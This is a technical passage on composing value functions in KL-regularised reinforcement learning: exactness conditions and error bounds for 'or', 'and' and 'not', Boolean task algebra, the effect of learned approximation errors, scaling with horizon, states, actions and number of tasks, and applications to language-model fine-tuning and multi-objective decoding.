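The argument about the bonus for averaged Q-functions also works here, and it gives a simpler result. Q_comp is the exact optimal Q-function for the reward F(r) − δ. If δ is never negative, the real task pays at least that much at every step, so the composed policy earns at least Q_comp:

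Q_comp ≤ Q_π ≤ Q_opt

An agent that acts on max(Q_A, Q_B) therefore does at least as well on "A or B" as the larger of Q_A and Q_B predicts, even when the dynamics are random and there are rewards along the way. For the minimum and the average, the order is Q_π ≤ Q_opt ≤ Q_comp, so the agent may earn much less than Q_comp predicts. Before the fork, the minimum rule gives 1.434, but each branch has a reward of 0 under one of the tasks, so no policy can earn more than 0.

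### Why negation is the hardest case

A Q-function records the best the agent can do for A. "Not A" requires the value of avoiding A, which depends on the worst available outcomes for A.

At the fork, −Q_A is correct, at −2 for left and 0 for right. It is wrong one step earlier, for a forced move into the fork. With τ = 1 and no discounting, −Q_A for that move is −1.434, but the true value is log((e⁻² + 1)/2) = −0.566, because an agent avoiding A goes right 88% of the time. The composed value is too low by 0.868, twice the error of the average for "A and B" on the same fork.

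The error shrinks to 0.100 at τ = 10 and grows to 1.861 at τ = 0.1. As τ falls to zero, the error approaches 2, the difference between the best and worst outcomes for A. This is because negating a maximum gives the negative of A's best outcome, but the correct value for "not A" is the negative of A's worst outcome.

As a result, the agent tends to avoid places from which A is merely reachable. Suppose it can enter the fork or leave by the side exit, which gives a reward of 1.2 under A and therefore −1.2 under "not A". The fork is better because, once there, the agent can turn right and lose nothing. But the fork's value under −Q_A is −1.434, so at τ = 1 the composed policy enters it 44% of the time, compared with 65% for the optimal policy, and the regret is 0.093. At τ = 0.1 the composed policy almost never enters the fork, and the regret is 1.13.

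Negation can also remove the agent's incentive to do a task it is supposed to do. Suppose the agent wants B but not A, with the reward (r_B − r_A)/2. At zero temperature, going right at the fork is worth 1. Everywhere before the fork, however, the prizes for A and B are equally close, so Q_A and Q_B are both 2 and the composed value of entering is 0. The agent would therefore prefer a side exit worth 0.1.

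For longer logical expressions, even the direction of the error can be unknown. Adamczyk and colleagues show that bounds of the same kind can be chained if the outer function is non-decreasing, so max(Q_A, −Q_B) is a lower bound for "A or not B". For "A and not B", the minimum raises the estimate and the negation lowers it, so the composed value can be too low or too high. At zero temperature, a forced move into the fork has a composed value of −2 for "A and not B", but the true value is 0. On a two-step route with no choices, if A gives 1 on the first step only and B gives −1 on the second step only, the composed value is 1 and the true value is 0.

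### Storing a value for every goal

The Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues makes all three operations exact by storing more information and restricting the tasks. Their theorem applies to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. It assumes the same conditions as the "or" theorem, including deterministic dynamics, no discounting, and rewards that differ only at a shared set of goals.

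For each task, the agent learns a goal-wise Q-function Q(s,g,a), the value of taking action a in state s when goal g is the only acceptable place to finish. Finishing anywhere else incurs a penalty large enough that the agent never gains by doing so. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty using the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, and suggest that in practice it can be the lowest number the computer can represent.

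With such a penalty, the best route to g is the same in every task, so the goal-wise Q-function splits into two parts:

Q_A(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_A(g)

G is the total reward on the way to g, which all tasks share, and r_A(g) is the reward on arrival. The formula for negation is

Q_notA(s,g,a) = Q_max(s,g,a) + Q_min(s,g,a) − Q_A(s,g,a)

where Q_max and Q_min belong to the tasks that give the highest and lowest possible reward at every goal. Substituting the two parts shows why it works. G appears twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves G + r_max + r_min − r_A, so only the reward on arrival changes. For "or" and "and", the agent takes the maximum or minimum of the base values separately for each goal. Since G is common to both tasks, this gives G plus the maximum or minimum of the two rewards.

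For each action, the agent finds the highest value over goals, then picks the action where this value is largest. The table shows the values at zero temperature of a forced move into the fork, with a reward of −0.1. The possible rewards at each goal are 0 and 2.

| Task | Finish left | Finish right | Best over goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Highest reward everywhere | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
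| Lowest reward everywhere | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Not A | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Applying the negation formula to the ordinary values in the last column would give 1.9 − 0.1 − 1.9 = −0.1 instead of 1.9. The agent must therefore combine the tasks before it maximises over goals.

Goal-wise values also solve the earlier three-door problem, where only the distant door satisfies both tasks. The minimum is low for the two nearby doors, which each satisfy one task, and high for the distant one. In the corridor with a beige square one step to the left and a blue square five steps to the right, the averaged Q-function gave a tie for "blue and square". If an unwanted object gives no reward, the goal-wise minimum is −0.1 for the beige square and 0.5 for the blue one, so the agent moves from the start toward the blue square.

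Nangue Tasse (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition*, shows that the negation formula still works when goals have graded rewards, although some laws of logic no longer hold. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 2 and A gives a goal 1.2, then "not A" gives it 0.8, and "A or not A" gives it 1.2 instead of the full 2. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2025) develop this more general theory in *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*.

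### How much the agent has to learn

Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks in a grid of four rooms, each with one goal. The tasks were to reach either top room and to reach either left room. The agent could then solve all 16 logical combinations of them, including "neither top nor left", whose only goal was not a target of either base task. Learning goal-wise values took more experience than learning ordinary ones, but only by a constant factor. In a later experiment with 121 goals, Nangue Tasse needed seven base tasks, while a method limited to "or" needed 121.

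Even seven is more than necessary. If each goal has only two possible rewards, the goal-wise values for that goal must match those of either the highest-reward or the lowest-reward task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof therefore store only the goal-wise functions for these two tasks, apply the logic to lists of acceptable goals, and copy each goal's values from the appropriate function. In their experiments, learning more base tasks did not improve the final performance. Nangue Tasse shows that one goal-wise function is enough if the agent also knows the new task's rewards at the goals, because the agent can then replace the old reward on arrival with the new one.

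The agent is now composing knowledge of how to reach every goal, and the logical operations only determine which goals count. This approach suits tasks that amount to reaching one of several known goals. Like the "or" theorem, it does not cover penalties along the way that apply to only one task.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested violations of their assumptions in the four rooms. They added small rewards near the goals, let tasks end in different places, and made moves slip at random. Across 100,000 episodes, most of the 16 composed policies were optimal or very close to it. The added rewards were a mild test, since they were at most 0.1 per step, compared with 2 for reaching a goal.

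### The same method with a KL penalty

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's June 2026 review of follow-up work mentions no entropy-regularised version of the Boolean task algebra, but one follows from the log-sum-exp theorem of van Niekerk and colleagues, under the same conditions.

Suppose finishing anywhere except g has a reward of minus infinity. Then exp(Q_A(s,g,a)/τ) is a sum over all routes from s to g that start with action a, where each route contributes its probability under π0 times the exponential of its total reward divided by τ. Every route ends with the same reward r_A(g), so Q_A(s,g,a) again equals G(s,g,a) + r_A(g), and the goal-wise formulas for "or", "and" and "not" remain exact.

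Only the last step changes. Adding up the routes to all the goals replaces the maximum over goals with a log-sum-exp:

Q_A(s,a) = τ log Σ_g exp(Q_A(s,g,a)/τ)

For a forced move with no reward into the fork at τ = 1, G is −log 2 = −0.693 for either goal. The goal-wise values for A are 1.307 for left and −0.693 for right, and their log-sum-exp is 1.434, the correct value. The negation formula swaps the two values and again gives 1.434. This is correct because, with possible rewards of 0 and 2, "not A" on the fork is the same task as B. Flipping the sign of the goal rewards instead gives values of −2.693 and −0.693, which combine to the true value of −0.566.

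In practice the penalty for a wrong goal must be finite but large compared with τ. After exponentiation, a penalty of 10 makes a route's contribution negligible at τ = 1, but only reduces it to 37% at τ = 10.

### The same method with random dynamics

Random dynamics do not affect the goal-wise operations if each goal has two possible rewards. The goal-wise values for a goal g depend on the task only through the reward at g, so there are two correct sets of values for g, one for each reward, and every operation returns one of them. Nangue Tasse notes that the proofs do not rely on deterministic dynamics.

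The difficulty is in turning goal-wise values into actions. In van Niekerk and colleagues' counterexample, one action always reaches either the purple or the blue goal, with equal probability, so it is ideal for "purple or blue". But the action's value for each goal includes the penalty for finishing at the other, so both values are very low and the agent chooses another action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the maximum over goals never overestimates the true value, because the penalised rewards never exceed the real ones, but the large penalty can make it far too low.

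Nangue Tasse gives a regret bound that allows random dynamics, in a chapter based on *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*. With exact goal-wise values, the regret is zero if the new task has one acceptable goal. If it has several, the regret is at most

2R_Δ/(1−γ)

where R_Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. This second bound is too weak to be useful. With rewards from −0.1 per step to 2 for a goal and a discount of 0.95, it equals 84, although every return lies between −2 and 2.

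A much better general bound may not be possible for a small library, because in Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's worst case every set of acceptable goals requires a different action. They point to work on special cases where exact composition is still possible, including Infante and colleagues' work on Todorov's linearly solvable problems.

The table covers both ordinary and goal-wise Q-functions. "Goal tasks" are tasks that meet the conditions of the "or" theorem. The last column is for ordinary Q-functions outside the exact cases. An agent can also use these one-sided bounds to correct its estimates while it learns a new task.

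| Operation | Exact when | Otherwise, the composed value is |
|---|---|---|
| A or B (weighted log-sum-exp) | Goal tasks | Never too high if rewards differ only at the goals; could be either if they differ elsewhere |
| A or B (maximum) | Goal tasks at zero temperature, or at any temperature with goal-wise values | Never too high |
| A and B (average) | The base policies agree in every later state | Never too low |
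| A and B (minimum) | Goal tasks with goal-wise values | Never too low |
| Not A (−r) | All actions are equally good for A in every later state | Never too high |
| Not A (r_max + r_min − r) | Goal tasks with goal-wise values | Could be either |

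## What do errors in learned Q-functions do to the bounds?

All the results so far assume exact base Q-functions, but a neural network only approximates them. If each learned Q-function is within ε of the true one at every state and action, this adds at most Lε to the error of the composed Q-function. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the composition formula, which is the most its output can change when no input changes by more than 1.

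L is 1 for the average, the maximum, the minimum, the sign flip −Q, and the log-sum-exp with weights that sum to one. L is 3 for multiplying a Q-function by 3. It is also 3 for the goal-wise formula for "not A", because that formula combines three learned functions and their errors can add up.

### A small error over a long horizon

Adamczyk and colleagues extend their two-sided bounds to this case. Let Q_comp now be the function composed from the learned Q-functions, and let C be the error term calculated from it. For formulas that never overestimate when the inputs are exact, such as the maximum, the bounds become

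Q_comp − Lε ≤ Q_opt ≤ Q_comp + C + 2Lε/(1−γ)

The two allowances swap sides for the average and the minimum. The paper proves this for one base task without regularisation. The same argument also works for several tasks and the soft case, because changing every Q-value by at most ε changes the soft value by at most ε.

With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the allowance is 0.1 on one side and 20 on the other. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so an error of 0.1 in the input Q-functions loosens the second side of the bound by a fifth of the range of possible returns.

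The factor 1/(1−γ) comes from C, the optimal value of a task whose reward is the Bellman residual. The residual contains Q_comp, which may be off by Lε, and the discounted value of the next state, which may be off by γLε, so the residual at each step can be off by (1+γ)Lε, or 0.199. C adds up residuals over an effective horizon of 100 steps, so it can be off by 19.9. The remaining 0.1 is the error in Q_comp itself.

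So the errors barely affect the composed Q-values, but they accumulate in the estimate of how wrong those values are. The allowance of 20 is also larger than necessary. The proof of the side that contains C never uses the assumption that the base Q-functions are optimal, so that side holds for learned Q-functions without an allowance, provided the agent calculates C exactly. The residual already includes their errors, so the lemma's allowance includes them a second time.

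The error term of Haarnoja and colleagues, C\*, has a different weakness. Let ρ_A = r_A + γE[V_A(s′)] − Q_A be the residual of the learned Q_A on its own task, and define ρ_B in the same way. Repeating the earlier derivation for the average without assuming that these are zero gives a composite residual of

(ρ_A + ρ_B)/2 − γE[τ d(s′)]

C\* contains only the second term, which measures disagreement between the policies. If both networks overvalue the same action by 5, their policies agree on it, so this term stays small and C\* does not reflect the error. This could easily happen if the two networks have the same design and learn from the same data.

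### From wrong values to lost reward

Suppose an agent can work for a reward of 0.19 per step or idle for a reward of 0, and neither action ends the episode. Tasks A and B both have these rewards, so composing their exact Q-functions by average, maximum or minimum introduces no error. At γ = 0.99 and zero temperature, working is worth 19, and idling for one step before working is worth 18.81. If the learned values are 0.1 too low for working and 0.1 too high for idling, they become 18.90 and 18.91. Errors of about half a percent therefore make the agent idle forever and lose the full 19.

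In general, a greedy agent whose composed Q-values are within η of the true ones can lose up to 2η at each decision, or 2η/(1−γ) in total. η includes the learning errors and the formula's value gap.

The entropy term improves this considerably. Each decision then costs τ KL(π_comp‖π_opt). A standard inequality for bounded random variables, Hoeffding's lemma, limits this cost to η²/(2τ), so the total regret is at most

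η² / (2τ(1−γ))

With η = 0.1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 instead of 20. The working agent's regret is 0.499, very close to this limit. However, this agent has less to lose, because even its optimal policy works only 55% of the time and collects 10.4 of the available 19.

The advantage disappears at low temperatures, because the Boltzmann policy divides every error by τ. If the errors on two actions differ by 0.2, the ratio of the actions' probabilities changes by a factor of 1.2 at τ = 1, 7.4 at τ = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at τ = 0.01. In the table, the better of two actions has a true value 0.2 higher than the other's, but its learned value is 0.1 lower.

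| Temperature | Optimal policy picks the better action | Composed policy picks it | Loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 48% | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 27% | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | almost always | almost never | 0.200 |

Temperatures this low are common. Hunt and colleagues used 0.05 for their five-jointed arm and 0.1 for the ant. The arm's discount was 0.99 and its targets were worth at most 1 per step, so its discounted rewards could add up to about 100. A difference of 0.1 between the errors on two actions is a thousandth of that total, but at τ = 0.05 it changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 7.4.

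### Why nobody knows ε

An agent can't measure ε without the true Q-function, but it can measure the Bellman residual, which is the amount by which its learned Q-function fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. If the residual is at most ρ at every state and action, the learned Q-function is within ρ/(1−γ) of the true one. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an ε of at most 0.1 therefore requires every residual to be at most 0.001. If residuals can reach 0.01, ε can be as large as 1, and the allowance in the lemma grows to 200, which is twice the largest possible return.

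Training doesn't control the largest residual. Haarnoja and colleagues note that they cannot apply the soft Bellman equation exactly to a neural network, so they minimise the squared residual averaged over the data. Suppose the root-mean-square residual is 0.01 and a doorway makes up one in 10,000 of the training samples. The residual at the doorway could be as large as 1, because that would add only 0.0001 to the mean squared residual. If the new task leads through that doorway in every episode, the agent could meet this large residual every time, despite the small average.

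Even the average error is hard to read from the training loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with enough data the usual loss approaches the mean squared residual plus the variance of the next state's value. If an action leads equally often to states worth 0 and 2, then without discounting the loss is 1 even when the Q-value is exactly right. With random dynamics, a high loss may therefore be harmless, and noise can make a real error hard to detect.

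### A bound that uses averages

Wu and colleagues also prove a regret bound that doesn't need a worst case. It covers tasks with H steps and no discounting, and has a version for entropy-regularised learning. Let e_opt be the root-mean-square residual per step along the path of the optimal policy, and e_π the same quantity along the path of the Boltzmann policy the agent actually follows. Then

regret ≤ H (e_opt + e_π)

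With 100 steps and a typical residual of 0.1 on both paths, the limit is 20.

The proof splits the regret into three parts. The first is how much the learned Q-function undervalues the steps of the optimal policy, and the second is how much it overvalues the steps of the agent's Boltzmann policy. The third compares the two policies using the learned Q-function, and it cannot be positive because the Boltzmann policy is the best policy for that function. If the Q-function is the average of two exact Q-functions, it undervalues nothing, and the second part is the accumulated disagreement B from the earlier regret bound.

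The agent needs accurate values only on the two paths, but its training data may not include either. If a path visits each state-action pair at most κ times as often as the training data does, its mean squared residual is at most κ times the one in the data. For example, if κ is 100, a root-mean-square residual of 0.01 in training guarantees at most 0.1 on the path. If the path includes an action that the data never contains, there is no guarantee.

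An agent training on a task keeps adding its own recent experience to the data. Wu and colleagues tested how much this experience matters by changing which stored transitions the network learned from. For a simulated humanoid learning to run, favouring recent transitions improved performance by 17% to 30% over uniform sampling, while favouring old ones made it worse. Favouring transitions with large errors, wherever they came from, helped very little and took several times as long. The researchers see the last result as support for their bound. However, favouring recent data also strengthens the training signal, which was the method's main purpose, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of recent experience. A composed policy used without further training has no recent experience of its own.

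### Where the composed policy goes

For "A or B", this is often not a problem. Under the conditions of the exact theorem, a base policy's probability of producing an episode is proportional to the episode's probability under π0 times the exponential of its total reward divided by τ. The composite task adds these exponentials, so from any starting state, the probability of an episode under the composed policy is a weighted average of its probabilities under the base policies. If the data contains equally many episodes from A's policy and B's policy, with the same starting states, anything the composed policy visits appears at least half as often in the data, so κ is at most 2.

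The average for "A and B" has no such protection, because it multiplies the base policies' probabilities. Suppose three actions are available at every step:

| Action | Policy A | Policy B | Composed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for A only | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.187 |
| Good for B only | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.187 |
| Acceptable for both | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.625 |

Each base policy takes the shared action 10% of the time, but the composed policy takes it 62.5% of the time. A route that needs five shared actions in a row occurs in one in 100,000 episodes under either base policy, and in almost one in ten under the composed policy. The agent spends much of its time in states where it has very little data, and reaching those states is the reason for composing the tasks.

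Errors in a composed Q-function also tend to persist if the agent uses it without further training. An agent that is still learning tries an action it overvalues, gets a lower return than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. Without that correction, the agent makes the same mistake in every episode.

To broaden their data, Hunt and colleagues trained every base Q-function on the pooled experience of all the base tasks and started training episodes from random positions. While exploring, the agents used twice the normal temperature, took a uniformly random action 10% of the time, and added noise to their actions. These steps were enough for the point mass and the ant, but the arm and the jumping ball also needed the extra policy described earlier. How the methods would perform with poorer coverage is therefore unknown.

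The composed policy in the cylinder experiment worked despite thin coverage, probably because the rewards were smooth functions of distance, which gave the network a good chance of extrapolating its values correctly to new positions. Values around a single narrow doorway or a sudden penalty would be harder to extrapolate.

### Estimating the soft value from samples

With a few discrete actions, an agent can calculate the soft value exactly. With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral, which the agent has to estimate from a sample. Hunt and colleagues draw actions from a proposal distribution, average exp(Q/τ) with weights that correct for that distribution, and take the logarithm. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the integral, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave.

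The bias can be large if good actions are rare. Suppose Q is 1 in a thousandth of the action range and 0 elsewhere, π0 is uniform and τ = 0.05. The true soft value is 0.655. With 200 uniformly drawn actions, there is an 82% chance that none is good, in which case the estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.134. With 20,000 samples, the bias would be about 0.001.

Hunt and colleagues used 200 samples during training, but they fitted the proposal distribution to the Boltzmann policy, so good actions were not rare among the samples. They found the estimates accurate enough when the fit was close. For a composed policy, they multiplied the proposals of the two base policies. This works well if the policies agree, but if they conflict, the best action may be one that neither proposal covers. They therefore sampled from an equal mixture of both base proposals, their product and the uniform distribution,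 in the hope that at least one of them covers good actions. To choose actions, they used 50 samples in training and 1,000 on the new tasks.

Noise in the Q-values has the opposite effect, because the soft value gives more weight to actions whose values are too high. If many equally good actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the soft value is too high by 0.005 at τ = 1 and by 0.05 at τ = 0.1. Composition can also add bias. If A and B give an action the same true value and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum is too high by 0.056 on average and the minimum is too low by the same amount, while the average adds no bias.

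Small biases matter because they accumulate through the Bellman equation. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.005 in every soft value can become an error of 0.5 in the Q-function. The two kinds of bias have opposite signs, but there is no reason for them to cancel.

The agent also needs a way to draw actions from the composed policy. Haarnoja and colleagues train a second network to do this with Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of sampled actions towards high Q-values while keeping them spread out. If the network samples from only one of two equally good groups of actions, the agent loses τ log 2, or about 0.69τ, at every decision, as measured by the composed Q-function.

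### The error term is learned too

In large problems, the agent must estimate C as well. Adamczyk and colleagues show that if this estimate is also within ε, the bound loosens by only another ε, from 20 to 20.1 in the earlier example. But C is a value function with the same long horizon as the others, so its ε is just as hard to establish. C also follows the worst action at each step, and the data may contain very little about where those actions lead.

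A network trained on squared error is as likely to be too low as too high, and in any state where a learned C is too low, it is not an upper bound. The learned C is still a useful estimate of the error, but it is not a guaranteed bound.

The divergence correction of Hunt and colleagues has a similar limitation. They describe its training loss as challenging to estimate because it depends on two policies at once. Each update's target uses the logarithm of a sample average, which combines both learned base Q-functions with the current estimate of the correction. This logarithm is too low on average, which makes the correction too large.

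Even a perfect calculation of the correction would leave the base errors in place. Substituting the learned Q-functions into the correction theorem shows that the corrected Q-function is optimal for the reward

r − (ρ_A + ρ_B)/2

The correction removes the error due to disagreement but leaves the average residual of the base Q-functions, which can build up over the whole effective horizon.

### Does only the ranking of actions matter?

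At zero temperature, behaviour depends only on which action has the highest value, so the learned values can be wrong without changing it. The agent still chooses the best action if that action's true value exceeds the second-best's by more than twice the largest error. In the example of working and idling, the lead was 0.19 and the errors were 0.1, so the lead fell just short of the required 0.2. At a positive temperature, the sizes of the differences between values also affect behaviour.

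Adamczyk and colleagues found a case where the reply holds. They trained networks directly on "left or bottom" in a small maze, using the maximum of the two base Q-functions as a lower bound on the new Q-values. One agent applied the bound only when choosing actions, by raising any value that fell below it. This agent earned high rewards, but its network's Q-values still violated the bound about as much as those of a network trained without it. Errors mattered less in this maze because the solution to either base task also solves the composite task. The researchers conclude that good performance is not evidence of accurate Q-values.

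The composed Q-function has to rank the actions correctly, and correct rankings in the base Q-functions do not ensure this. Suppose the fork has a prize of 2 on the left for task A and 3 on the right for task B, and the temperature is zero. If the learned Q_A is too high by 1.5 for both actions, the agent still performs task A perfectly. But the maximum of Q_A and Q_B is now 3.5 for left and 3 for right, so on "A or B" the agent goes left and gets 2 instead of 3.

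This error does not affect the average, but an error of scale does. If the learned Q_B is half its true size, the agent still performs task B perfectly. However, the averaged values, which should be 1 for left and 1.5 for right, become 1 and 0.75, so the agent again goes the wrong way. Testing the agent on the two base tasks would not have revealed either problem, because it would have scored perfectly on both.

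## Why do the guarantees weaken as problems grow, even with exact Q-functions?

Even with exact base Q-functions, the bounds for the averaged Q-function loosen as the horizon, the state space, the action space or the number of tasks grows. A looser bound sometimes, but not always, means that the average itself has become worse.

### Longer horizons

Suppose τ = 1 and the disagreement term is at most δ in every state. C\*, which bounds the value gap, sums the disagreement along the worst path, so it is at most γδ/(1−γ). D\*, the regret bound of Haarnoja and colleagues, sums C\*, so it is at most γ²δ/(1−γ)². The sharper regret bound B sums the disagreement along the composed policy's path and is also at most γδ/(1−γ).

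The table uses δ = 0.434, the disagreement at the original fork. The last row is a bound that can be computed without knowing the base policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 2 and the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a policy can lose at most 2 in reward and log 2 in KL penalty at each later step.

| Ceiling | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap (C\*) | 3.9 | 43 |
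| Regret (B) | 3.9 | 43 |
| Regret (D\*) | 35 | about 4,250 |
| Regret, from the reward range alone | 24 | 267 |

With these numbers, the ceiling on D\* is higher than the trivial limit once the effective horizon exceeds about seven steps. The ceiling on B is 16% of the trivial limit at every horizon. Most of the apparent weakening therefore occurs because D\* is a sum of sums.

The value gap can reach its upper bound, for example when the agent returns to the fork after every choice. At γ = 0.9, the averaged Q-function gives each action a value of 13.9, while the true value is 10. At γ = 0.99, these values are 143 and 100. The error grows elevenfold but stays at roughly 40% of the true value. The regret is zero in both cases because the composed policy chooses left and right equally often, which is optimal.

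A longer horizon can also raise δ itself. Suppose the agent chooses left or right once, then receives a reward of 2 on every step under the matching task and nothing under the other. The choice changes each base Q-value by 20 at γ = 0.9 and by 200 at γ = 0.99, so the disagreement at that state is 9.3 and 99.3 respectively. The ceiling γδ/(1−γ) is very loose here because it is calculated as if the agent met the same disagreement at every step. At γ = 0.9, the ceiling for a forced move just before the choice is 84, but the actual error is 8.4.

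### More states

C\* measures the discounted disagreement that a hypothetical agent would collect if it sought disagreement out, so a single region can account for most of it. Suppose the base policies agree everywhere except in one room, ten steps away, where the disagreement term is 1. At γ = 0.99, that agent walks straight to the room and stays there, which makes C\* about 90. If the composed policy enters the room in one episode out of 1,000, B is at most 0.09. A larger state space has more places where such a room could be.

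Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that their regret bound becomes tight if the base policies agree in the states the composed policy visits. This is true of B but not of D\*, which follows the composed policy but adds C\* at every step. C\* includes the room whether or not the composed policy goes there. If the room is always about ten steps away, D\* is roughly 9,000.

The share of states where the base policies conflict matters less than how often the composed policy reaches them. In the "tricky" grid of Hunt and colleagues, the base policies were compatible in many of the 64 states, but averaging still failed because the agent's values led it to the small region where the policies conflicted.

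C\* also takes a lot of computation, because calculating it requires a value for every state and action, just as solving the new task does. A planar arm with five joints has ten billion states if each joint angle and velocity is divided into ten settings. Each sweep of the Bellman equation multiplies the remaining error by γ, so at γ = 0.99 it takes nearly 700 sweeps to reduce the error a thousandfold. An agent with enough computing power to do this could solve the composite task directly, without the bound.

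Dividing the largest disagreement by 1−γ, as in the table above, takes less computation. But finding that disagreement also requires searching all the states, and the result will be too small if the search misses the room where it occurs.

### More action dimensions

A robot's action usually has several parts, such as one torque for each joint. If each base policy chooses these parts independently, the sum of √(π_A π_B) over all actions factors into one such sum per joint. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the joints' disagreements add up. Eight joints with a disagreement of 0.434 each give a total of 3.47. At γ = 0.99, this raises the upper bound on C\* from 43 for one joint to about 344 for all eight.

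The Q-values also limit how large the disagreement in any state can be. As shown earlier, τd is at most a quarter of the range of Q_B − Q_A across actions. A total of 3.47 at τ = 1 therefore requires a range of at least 13.9. If both Q-functions lie between 0 and 2, the range is at most 4, and the disagreement cannot exceed 1 however many joints the robot has.

Disagreement therefore grows with the number of joints only if the differences in value grow too. Suppose every joint faces its own fork and the reward is the sum over joints. With eight joints, the averaged value is 11.5 and the true value is 8. The error is 43% of the true value, the same as for one joint.

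Joints on which the two tasks agree add nothing. This may help explain why averaging worked on Haarnoja and colleagues' seven-jointed robot but failed on Hunt and colleagues' eight-jointed ant. The robot's two base tasks both rewarded moving towards the same block, while the ant's base tasks had different targets.

### More tasks

For K base policies with non-negative weights w_k that sum to one, the disagreement term becomes

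d(s) = −log Σ_a Π_k π_k(a|s)^(w_k)

The derivation for two policies still works when these powers replace the square root. Kurennoy and colleagues use the equivalent form d = Σ_k w_k KL(π_comp‖π_k), the weighted average divergence of the composed policy from the base policies.

A junction with K exits shows how the error depends on K. Each task gives a reward of 2 for a different exit, so the averaged reward is 2/K for every exit.

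| Tasks | True value | Averaged value, τ = 1 | Averaged value, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.434 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.823 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.494 | 2 |

At τ = 1, the overestimate rises from 43% of the true value with two tasks to 147% with ten. At zero temperature with ten tasks, the junction is worth 2 under each base task, so the average is also 2, but the agent can collect only one of the ten prizes and gets 0.2. It would therefore turn down a side exit worth 1.9 under every task and enter the junction.

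Checking the tasks in pairs does not rule this out. Suppose the junction has three exits, and task A gives a reward of 1 for exits 1 and 2, task B for exits 2 and 3, and task C for exits 1 and 3. Every pair of tasks shares an exit, so at zero temperature the average of any two Q-functions is exact. But no exit satisfies all three tasks, so averaging all three Q-functions gives the junction a value of 1, when its true value is 2/3.

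For the same reason, the 45 pairwise corrections in Hunt and colleagues' method are not enough for ten tasks. The other 968 combinations contain three or more tasks and need the general correction, which Hunt and colleagues expect to be much harder to learn.

### Random moves and reward density

Adamczyk and colleagues ran their maze experiments at temperatures of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and 0. The reward for each step was −1, or −1/2 on a few squares at the edges of the maze. The value gap was smallest when moves rarely slipped. The theory predicts this for formulas such as the maximum and minimum, because swapping the order of the formula and the average over next states adds a separate error when moves are random.

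The tests with randomly placed rewards used 6×6 and 10×10 grids with deterministic moves, τ = 0.2, rewards between 0 and 1, and 1,000 random pairs of tasks for each setting. On both grids, the approximation was good at low reward density and poor at a certain higher density.

A rough calculation suggests why, assuming that the temperature is zero and the agent can go to the best square and stay there. In a 6×6 grid, the average overestimates the reward per step by about 0.16 if each task has one rewarded square, 0.30 if each has six, and 0.08 if all 36 squares have a reward. With one rewarded square per task, there is little reward to overestimate. With six, each task usually has a very good square, but the two tasks rarely share one. With all 36, some square is likely to be good for both.

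Composition is difficult when one task has many attractive options but few of them suit the other task. A denser reward therefore does not always make composition harder. The grids had at most 100 states, so the results may not carry over to much larger problems.

### Language models and "A or B"

Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty is a much larger problem of the same kind. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, model it as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, so the dynamics are deterministic. The reward comes only when the text is finished, and there is no discount. Young, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that without discounting, the KL penalties at each step are equivalent to a single penalty on the whole sequence.

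The exact theorem for "A or B" applies here if the fine-tuned models share a reference model, a temperature and a length limit. The weighted log-sum-exp of their token-level Q-functions is then exact, regardless of text length or vocabulary size.

The composed policy is also easy to run. For each prompt, the agent draws one fine-tuned model at random and uses it to generate the whole response. The probability of choosing model k is proportional to w_k exp(V_k/τ), where V_k is the soft value of the prompt under task k. Estimating V_k is harder. It depends on the average of exp(r_k/τ) over responses from the reference model, so it takes many samples if good responses are rare.

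### Language models and "A and B"

Developers more often want a response that is good in several ways at once, such as helpful and harmless. The correct policy for the averaged reward multiplies the models' probabilities of complete responses, but decoders usually multiply next-token probabilities. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that normalising over complete responses would mean going through every possible one, and they also work token by token. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses a similar step and calls it an "autoregressive approximation".

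For exactly optimal models, multiplying next-token probabilities is equivalent to averaging token-level Q-functions. Each model's log-probability relative to the reference model is (Q_k − V_k)/τ, and V_k is the same for every next token, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The token-level decoder therefore does not account for later disagreement, just as the averaged Q-function does not at the fork.

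The two-token example of Kurennoy and colleagues shows how the error grows with length. One copy of it has a value gap of 0.288 and a regret of 0.032, in units of τ. The gap and the regret add up to 0.319, which is B. For a text of 500 independent copies, or 1,000 tokens, the numbers are:

| Quantity | Size, in units of τ |
|---|---|
| Value gap | 144 |
| Regret | 16 |
| B | 160 |
| D\* | about 128,000 |

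The regret and B both grow in proportion to length, while D\* grows with the square of length. But the regret is only a tenth of B, because most of the overestimate applies to all the options and does not change the decoder's choices.

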